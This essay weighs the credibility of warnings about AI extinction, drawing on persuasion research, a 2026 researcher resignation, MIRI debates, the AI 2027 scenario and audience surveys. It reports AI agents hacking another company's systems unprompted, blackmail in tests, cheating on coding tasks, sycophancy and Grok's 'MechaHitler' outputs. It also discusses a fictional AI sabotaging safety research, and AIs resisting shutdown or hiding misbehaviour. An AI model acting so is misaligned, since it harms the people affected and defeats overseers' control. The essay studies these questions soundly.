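In an invented example, two witnesses each have a 30% chance of being reliable. They both make a plausible claim, which has a prior probability of 30% and which an unreliable witness would make 30% of the time. One witness raises the claim's probability to 51%, and both together raise it to 72%. If they instead make an odd claim, which has a prior of 1% and which an unreliable witness would make only 1% of the time, one witness raises its probability to 31%, but both together raise it to 95%, because two unreliable people would rarely make the same odd claim by chance.

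People who warn about AI are seldom independent of one another. Many have read the same books, know each other and work for the same few companies, so an unreliable person among them could easily pick up the claim from a colleague. Warnings would be stronger evidence if they came from people who had studied different evidence or had expected the danger to be small.

### Dire messages and unwelcome remedies

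Some people reject a dire message for reasons that have little to do with the speaker. In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that warnings about climate change can backfire among people who believe the world is basically fair. They argued that the thought of innocent people suffering terribly threatens that belief, so these people protect it by doubting the warning.

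In one study, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Those who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading about the consequences. In a second study by the same researchers, 45 adults unscrambled sentences that made the world seem either fair or unfair, then watched alarming videos about global warming. Those given the fair-world sentences ended up more sceptical than the others.

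These studies were small. In the first, the alarming article was also the one without solutions, so readers may have been reacting to the lack of solutions. The source model could also explain the results, because people who think the world is fair may consider mass suffering less likely to begin with, and would then lose more trust in anyone who predicts it.

In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a much larger study, which tested 11 brief ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The results give little support to the idea that dire messages generally backfire or that they generally work. Arousing negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1%. Making climate change feel closer increased belief the most, but by only 2.3%. None of the 11 methods increased the effort people put into a task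 that funded tree planting, and several reduced it. The benefits were mostly limited to people who weren't climate sceptics.

A fear-based warning about AI could follow the same pattern, with people who already agree passing it on while sceptics stay unmoved. A campaigner who judged the warning by how widely it spread would then greatly overestimate how convincing it was.

People may also reject a claim because they dislike what they would have to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. They showed Americans a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a possible remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% when it was a free-market solution, such as green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.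 In a separate experiment, people who favoured gun control played down how common violent burglaries were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The remedy someone proposes for a problem can be evidence about the speaker, but it isn't evidence about whether the problem exists. If someone has wanted to break up technology companies for twenty years and now says that AI will kill everyone unless governments break them up, a listener can reasonably suspect that he would have found a reason to break them up anyway. That suspicion supports a larger value of a, but it doesn't justify doubting a laboratory result that other people can repeat.

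### The warnings of September 2026

The researcher Jacob Coxon gave the most widely read recent warning when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, the post drew more than 125 million views.

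Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10 per cent within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

The two men made slightly different claims. Coxon's date was the end of this decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's figure covers about ten years. Someone could agree with Hubinger and think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. Both were worried about a future system that improves itself, and said that present systems are not the danger. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN there was "no risk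 of extinction" right now, because current models could at worst hack into things and damage infrastructure.

Those concessions should help their credibility a little, because a person who calls every AI system deadly would have said so about today's, and these two did not. But the concessions also mean that harm done by present systems is only indirect evidence for the warning. That includes the incident Coxon cited, in which he said OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company's systems of their own accord.

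Critics often call warnings like these vague, and they have a point about Coxon's "could", which fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 60%. Hubinger's ">10 per cent" is better, although it gives only a lower limit. Many critics also want to know how the killing would happen, which is a separate demand. In later interviews, Coxon added more claims instead of settling on one. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of the following year, and *WIRED* that people at Anthropic saw the next year or two as "crunch time". Losing control of AI is not the same as dying from it, and a listener who hears all these claims together may not know which to believe.

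Another complaint is that any estimate of the chance of extinction is guesswork. Hubinger's estimate does rest on judgement, and he presented it as his personal view. A sceptic's estimate of one in a million also rests on judgement, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The two estimates are equally hard to verify, but that gives a sceptic no reason to adopt Hubinger's. She should ask how likely the head of alignment science would be to hold such a view if the danger were small. It may be quite likely, because people who fear AI are more likely to choose that job.

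The most common accusation is that such warnings are marketing. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. Mint reports that he left Anthropic after four months, before the six months that employees must serve for their shares to vest. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

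Research on persuasion suggests that people are more convincing when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment that Nemecek describes, a convicted mobster and a prosecutor each argued for giving the police and courts either more power or less. The mobster was more persuasive when arguing for more power, and the prosecutor when arguing for less. When both called for more power, the mobster did slightly better than the prosecutor, though the difference was not statistically significant.

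Giving up shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but people can be sincere and wrong. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished in 1978 between a reporting bias, where listeners think a speaker is unwilling to tell the truth, and a knowledge bias, where they think he has a distorted view of it. His loss of the shares is good evidence against a reporting bias motivated by money, though Hanson would point to the 125 million views as another possible motive. Coxon's colleagues could still have talked one another into an exaggerated fear.

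How much a resignation tells us about the danger also depends on how many people could have resigned. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning of extinction even if the danger is negligible. The chance that at least one does so is over 99%. A single resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it feels to someone reading the thread, who hears from the person who left but not from the thousands who stayed. Coxon's claim that many of his colleagues share the fear would be stronger evidence if true, and an anonymous staff survey could check it.

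For now, the public has that claim mostly second-hand, through Coxon and then the press, and details have already changed. NDTV wrote that he had left Anthropic after three years, but he had spent only four months there. The three years covered his work at both companies. The error makes him seem to know Anthropic much better than he did, and it hides why he had no shares.

Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If that is true, it counts against the marketing theory, which predicts that companies would be at least as alarming in public as in private. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan also fits the theory poorly. Its defenders can answer that candour helps a company that sells itself as the responsible one, but by that reasoning almost anything Anthropic says would count as marketing. A sceptic who discounts the company's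 warnings on those grounds should discount its reassurances just as heavily, including Hubinger's statement that present models carry little risk.

Coxon said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. If solution aversion works for AI as it did for climate change, people who dislike such a ban will find his warning less believable than if he had only described the danger. He had also told the news site Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to win might lead it to do. Readers judging the case for a ban need to know this, because it means Coxon was predicting how the company would behave rather than reporting misconduct he had witnessed.

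## Asking how it would happen

Many critics of the September 2026 warnings wanted to know how AI would kill people. Answering them is risky, because every detail gives them something new to reject. The philosopher Karl Popper described a trade-off between how probable a claim is and how easily it can be tested. A forecast of rain on Friday and sunshine on Saturday asserts more than a forecast of rain on Friday alone, so it is less likely to come true. But it is easier to test, because the weather on either day could prove it wrong. Popper concluded that scientists who want informative theories can't also insist on probable ones.

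People who warn about AI therefore hear two opposite complaints. Critics call the warning untestable if it is only that AI could one day cause a catastrophe, and far-fetched if it is that AI will kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. Either complaint may be fair, but someone who makes both wants a claim that is specific and also probable, which takes very good evidence. Astronomers have such evidence for eclipses and can predict them to the second, but nobody has anything like it for superintelligence.

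In 1995, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied a similar trade-off in numerical estimates. They found that people who knew the right answer to a question often preferred a narrow range that just missed it to a wide range that contained it. If tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast of 18 to 20 may seem better than one of −10 to 40, although only the wide one was correct. Yaniv and Foster asked about quantities rather than disasters, but the same preference could explain why sceptics dismiss vague warnings that they can't call false. For example, hardly anyone would deny that AI could cause some kind of catastrophe, but the claim isn't very informative.

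### Warnings that name no mechanism

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI's *The Problem* describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Critics complained that the statement included no explanation of how AI would kill anyone.

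The statement doesn't say how extinction would happen, which let people with very different views sign it. Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The statement is compatible with all of these figures, and even with a 1% chance, because it is about priorities and gives no probability. It therefore doesn't show that experts expect extinction.

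Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, find the same vagueness in much of the research on losing control of AI. They say researchers have concentrated on showing that a catastrophe is conceivable and have given little practical guidance. For instance, they say Bengio and others warned in 2025 that an AI's aims could clash with ours, but didn't explain how the AI would then cause large-scale damage.

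This is mainly a complaint that vague warnings aren't useful, even when they're true. Dubber and Lazar themselves believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, through autonomous military programs that attack power and water supplies. The warning that "humanity could lose control of AI" covers both a sudden takeover by a superintelligence and what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI does more of the work of running the economy and the government. A minister would look for different signs and take different precautions depending on which of these they wanted to prevent.

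Dubber and Lazar add that, given such general arguments, we seem free to wait for clearer signs unless AI makes an abrupt and unexpected leap. That follows only if the signs would come early enough to act on, which many people who give these warnings deny.

### What a chess player can predict

People who defend a warning without a mechanism often compare it to predicting the result of a chess game. If you play the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, you can predict that you will lose, even though you can't predict his moves.

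The prediction is a good one because it rests on the players' ratings, not on particular moves. Chess federations rate players on their past results. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives an average of 0.99. Someone who knows that one player has such a lead can be confident of the result without knowing what moves will be played.

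The chess comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI can't beat us unless someone can name the winning move, but it relies on several assumptions about the contest. Chess players have opposing goals under the rules, whereas sceptics often doubt that an AI's aims would conflict with ours. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switch. Even a grandmaster might well lose to a club player after giving up a queen and both rooks. Finally, we can't rate a superintelligence as we rate chess players, because it has no past results.

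MIRI uses chess to argue that the aims would conflict. Stockfish, the leading chess program, keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans when something blocks them. MIRI expects any AI that is good at long, complicated projects to be just as persistent, and therefore to treat people who want to shut it down as obstacles. Stockfish is good evidence that a program can pursue a goal relentlessly without having feelings, but not that such a program will resist being switched off, since it deals only with moves on a board and can't take the off switch into account.

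### Could anything count against the theory?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is untestable. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and write that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. They say the book offers no theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They want such a theory, and don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof.

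They think the theory failed to predict several observations. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training didn't cover, yet they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee the rise of language models, or how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far more obedient because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

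Some of these complaints are hard to combine. If the theory implies that people should have caught AI plotting by now, it is testable and has failed. But if no evidence could count against the theory, the friendly behaviour doesn't count against it either. Barnett and colleagues can reply that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their claims whenever new evidence arrives or made them vague enough from the start to fit any evidence.

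Defenders say the theory doesn't predict plots this early. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. points out that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI would gain nothing by trying. MIRI argues that many of the problems it expects from superintelligence don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness is weak evidence of what it would do with more power.

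Barnett and colleagues say that this reasoning would also make us suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of secretly planning to poison everyone. They are right that counting the bad goals an AI might have doesn't show that it probably has one. But we trust the colleague because we have long experience of people like her, which we don't have with powerful AI, and because nobody corrected her thousands of times until she brought cookies.

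Yudkowsky and Soares also cite bad behaviour in support of their theory, which commits them to counting good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose a sceptic gives the theory a 10% chance, and thinks that tests would reveal serious misbehaviour 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise her estimate to 18%, but a test that found none would have lowered it to under 4%. The theory is testable to that extent, provided its defenders would also have lowered their confidence after such a result.

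The misbehaviour they cite includes blackmail in staged tests, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery of users, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this seems to come from "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that it all looks human, since people also flatter, cheat and admire Hitler. S.K. replies that hardly any human would turn into MechaHitler because of one badly written instruction, and that GPT-4o's fixation on spirals is hard to explain as a human drive.

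A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues called this quarrel a red herring, because an AI's aims need only differ from ours to be dangerous. Another commenter objected that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both had a point. "The AI's aims will differ from ours" is a weaker claim than "the AI's aims will be alien", so it is more probable, but it is also harder to test and gives less reason to expect that everyone will die.

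A correct prediction supports a theory only against rivals that predicted something else. The second commenter applied this to the claim that MIRI deserves credit for foreseeing the failures of today's AI. Researchers had seen AI programs exploit badly designed rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, they described a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards a target but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew that work could have expected similar failures today without believing that AI would cause human extinction.

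Some of MIRI's defenders make the related point that its views have done well compared with those of people who thought general-purpose AI was a distant prospect. MIRI's views have not yet been tested against those of people who expected such AI and thought it would be safe, but the claim that powerful AI will be safe is just as hard to test for now. This is a good reply to someone who is certain that AI will be safe. It gives less support to anyone who claims a 90% chance of extinction, because that claim needs strong evidence, and a theory of minds that justifies such confidence would presumably make some distinctive predictions about the minds we already have.

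MIRI does make predictions that could turn out wrong. It expects AI to appear more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks, and says that OpenAI's o1 model was more tenacious than earlier ones. It also expects deception to become a more serious problem as AI becomes more capable. If future systems carried out months of work but readily stopped when told to, or deceived people less as their abilities grew, that should count against MIRI's view. But MIRI also thinks training can change an AI's surface behaviour without changing its goals. Unless its researchers say beforehand what would convince them that the goals have changed too, they can dismiss any amount of good behaviour.

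Untestable claims can still be true. The forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts that arguments for likely extinction are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support. It says people's estimates therefore depend heavily on their priors and on how much they trust theory. The post is nevertheless optimistic that developers will make AI safe by improving it step by step.

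Barnett and colleagues share that optimism because they expect a long middle stage in which AI is strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something already in that position. Developers could find and fix problems during this stage. MIRI thinks the stage could be short, noting that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

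The essay dates from November 2025, before the hacking incident that Coxon cited. Hacking a company is much less extreme than plotting to kill everyone, but it is the kind of intermediate problem that Barnett and colleagues expect developers to learn from. The behaviour of later models will therefore be evidence about their view as well as MIRI's. The risks that Barnett and colleagues find most plausible are mundane behaviours that existing systems already show, such as flattery and cheating on tasks.

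### A scenario with dates

The AI Futures Project went to the other extreme in April 2025 by publishing *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI could take over. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, and China steals its leading model. AI then speeds up its own development until, about a year later, it is much better than the best humans at every mental task. OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down a little and switches to a safer method that works.

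Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described the same trade-off that Popper did in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were.

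Lifland also explained why a realistic story has to contain some unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%, but a writer who chose the most likely course for every month would include none. The authors therefore included some, and Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more, though he knows each one gives critics something to mock.

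A fair critic must separate the authors' predictions from the details they made up to fill the story. According to AXRP, they tried to choose the most likely version of the main developments, including the timing, the government's involvement and whether the AI would be misaligned, but they considered many of the details improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI's exact goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He thinks a misaligned AI that already ran everything would win with or without a biological weapon, so proof that the weapon wouldn't work would refute only a detail.

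In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The results were uneven:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% |
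| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade depends on how one averages the results. The 15 numerical predictions have a simple average of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure of 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate the result.

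It also depends on what counts as the prediction. One measure was the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time. The published graph of predicted progress on this measure contained an error. Actual progress was two thirds as fast as that graph showed, but slightly faster than a corrected version showed.

The authors had also revised their starting point, because they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their new figure for the end of that year was close to their original figure for its beginning. Outsiders can't check this speed-up as easily as they can check a company's revenue. In one controlled trial, programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, but in a survey, Anthropic's technical staff typically estimated that AI had doubled their coding output.

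At 65% of the original pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Adjusting a forecast in this way is reasonable, but it makes the scenario harder to refute, because almost any delay can be explained as a slower pace. The authors accept that events could take a different course entirely. Their forecast would be easier to test if they also said how slow progress would have to be before they abandoned the scenario.

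### How far early success supports the ending

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the early steps of a scenario, such as rapid progress and soaring revenue, will happen. She gives an AI takeover a 10% chance if they do and an 8% chance if they don't. The full scenario, in which the early steps happen and a takeover follows, then has a 5% chance. If the early steps happen, that chance rises to 10%.

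The scenario is now twice as probable, but the overall chance of a takeover has risen only from 9% to 10%. The opposite story, in which the same early steps lead to AI that stays under control, has also doubled in probability, from 45% to 90%. The early steps were evidence about how fast AI would develop, which is the same in both stories.

If a scenario's early predictions come true, that supports its ending more strongly when the same reasoning produced both. *AI 2027* meets that condition fairly well for the speed of progress, because the authors used numerical models to forecast when AI would automate coding and how quickly superintelligence would follow. They had no comparable model of whether the AI would be misaligned, which Lifland told AXRP was probably one of the hardest parts to predict. They worked out the AI's changing goals at a whiteboard, and he thinks they wrote it as misaligned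 largely because most of them already expected that. He said he was confused about how likely alignment is to succeed.

A reader of the LessWrong version, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, noticed the same gap. The reader wrote that the authors could grade their forecasts of test scores and revenue precisely, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Some of the correct predictions about AI's behaviour were also easy. For example, the authors admit that their description of how companies teach a model its rules was already true when they published it.

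Another comment there quotes a review of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. According to the review, the true figure was about 200%, and an error that large was enough to spoil the whole estimate. *AI 2027* could similarly be right about every data centre and still be wrong overall if it is wrong about alignment.

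### Which steps to watch

To judge a scenario, it helps to ask which of its steps people could observe soon and who predicts something different. *AI 2027* does well on the first question. In its scenario for 2026, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annual revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion, and by the end of the year AI makes progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast. Anyone who thinks AI is mostly hype should expect lower numbers. But someone who thinks AI will be powerful and safe could expect the same ones, so reaching them would do little to settle whether AI will kill us.

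Writing down the answers in advance helps. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a different scenario, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of eight major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would change each verdict.

In *AI 2027*, the company catches its AI misbehaving and can't fully train the behaviour out. This is the most useful step to watch because Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix such problems from one version to the next, and people could observe whether that happens before any catastrophe. It would favour *AI 2027* if the same misbehaviour kept returning in more capable models despite serious efforts to remove it, and Barnett and colleagues if it disappeared. But its disappearance would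 only count as evidence as far as developers can tell a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide it.

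## What experiments with AI warnings have found

Researchers who test AI warnings have rarely asked people whether the evidence is enough to support the claim. Most have also compared messages that differ in both their claims and their evidence. When a drastic message does badly, the claim may have been too strong, or the argument for it may have been poor.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, and published the results in 2024. The worried participants were all experts in a relevant field, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks they looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

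The median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median worried participant gave 20%, more than 150 times as high. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population, and people reporting very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

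The two questions differed in more than wording, so the increase doesn't show that sceptics just dislike the word "extinction". The second question covered a period about thirteen times as long, and it counted outcomes that humanity would survive. The longer period can't account for the whole increase if the risk stays constant, because 0.12% over 77 years would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand. The sceptics must have given a lot of weight to the milder outcomes, or expected most of the danger to come after 2100. They did expect AI to gain power slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, about four centuries after the worried group's date of 2045.

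The worried group saw the danger as concentrated in this century. At a constant rate, their 20% estimate for this century would have grown to more than 90% over a thousand years. They gave only 40%, even though the thousand-year question counted more kinds of harm.

These sceptics thought it quite possible that AI would eventually do enormous harm, but they doubted a more specific claim, with an early date and a permanent outcome. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to bring the median sceptic up to the worried group's 20% on the specific claim, but only about 1.6 to reach their 40% on the broader one.

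Neither group moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found about events before 2030 would, on average, close the 20-point gap by only about one point. There were only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so we can't infer much about sceptics in general from the exact figures. The participants were also estimating probabilities, not judging whether someone's evidence supported a warning.

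### AI experts who read a warning

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people about evidence. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again.

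One passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI's aims won't match ours. Another was from an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy that mostly warned about other technologies. A third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid near-future scenario. The last, which Field included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

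The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and all four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, Field had a good chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations. There may well be smaller differences in how persuasive the passages are.

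Field also asked the experts whether they found the "arguments and evidence presented in the reading" to be "plausible and convincing". Russell's passage scored best. Of all the questions in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the fit between claim and evidence, but it combines several judgements. An expert could give a low score because she thought the facts were wrong, thought they were too weak to support the conclusion, or found the conclusion absurd. The passages also differed in author, evidence and claim, so we can't tell from the scores which of these affected the experts' answers.

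The written comments are more informative. One expert, asked what was most implausible about the reading, answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another complained that the writer had naively extended a graph, and said that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length. Unlike the first expert, he saw some data but denied that they supported a claim about the future. A writer could answer him by explaining why the trend should continue.

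Before reading anything, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, since someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% can believe that others exaggerate it and still want researchers to work on it.

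Field suspects that many sceptics are unfamiliar with research on AI safety and have no deep disagreement with it. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. (Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

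### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and had collected objections from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the surveys that Soares and Kestin gave the audience before and after the event, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

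About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer after the event, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same one.

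People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

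The last row describes only ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, so it is very weak evidence that expertise makes people less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections, such as the one that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already taken Soares's arguments into account, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change their estimates.

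The audience also became more confident in their answers, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The rise was largest, at 0.80, among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Some of that confidence may have been premature, because the audience had spent an hour with one speaker and one moderator.

These results are not a good guide to how sceptics would respond, because more than half the audience put the risk at 40% or higher before Soares spoke. The survey would also have missed most changes in a sceptic's opinion. Moving from 50% to 70% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A sceptic who started at 1% and found the event equally strong evidence would have moved to about 2.3% and ticked "under 5%" both times.

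Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a room full of worried people. They acknowledge that the audience may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous.

They also asked the audience whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Before the talk, 43% of the audience had put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% must have thought catastrophe was less likely than not and still agreed that preventing it should be a global priority.

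### Arguments tried on the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* casts some doubt on the idea that warnings work mainly by giving people good reasons. If they did, bad arguments should be easy to tell from good ones. The report covers four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

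The pollsters included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. A high rating for an AI warning may therefore be weak evidence that people think it supports a conclusion about danger. Some participants may instead have been rating how well the text was written or how much they agreed with it.

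In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose changes it reports, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who became less worried still called the argument fairly compelling. In two later polls without counterarguments, estimates went up overall. In the main poll, 20% of participants (about 100 people) raised their estimates and 15% (about 75) lowered them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fourteen.

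The pollsters compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups within one poll, so something else may have changed between rounds. But three people lowered their estimates for every one who raised theirs. That is a large imbalance, and there are good reasons to expect it, since counterarguments are evidence too and a reader who has never thought about AI risk is learning both sides at once. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them, and estimates rose. One reader of the polls suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the effect would disappear. A writer who leaves out the objections may change opinions more, but the change may not last once the reader talks to a sceptic.

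The answer format also affected people's estimates, as it did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for risks as "1 in X". Participants could type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range. They gave substantially lower estimates with the buttons, possibly because options such as "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. With the slider, they changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is difficult to return to the same spot. Some changes that look like persuasion in such polls may therefore be accidental.

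The arguments that raised estimates most were about human activities getting out of control, for example because people have bad aims or dangerous tools, or because events move too fast. Arguments about AI as a hostile new species or a rival with its own goals came next. This fits the idea that people accept familiar dangers more readily, but only about 45 people read each argument in the main poll.

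An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all. A likely reason, noted by a commenter, is that poll participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". Their own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure reassured many of them. A number meant to shock can lower the estimate of anyone who started above it, though the same 5% might have alarmed a sceptic who started at 0.1%.

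Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, found much larger effects with a different question. He asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts and then say whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Reading and answering took three minutes on average, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. In the AI Impacts poll, which recorded people's estimates before and after, 65% did not change their answer.

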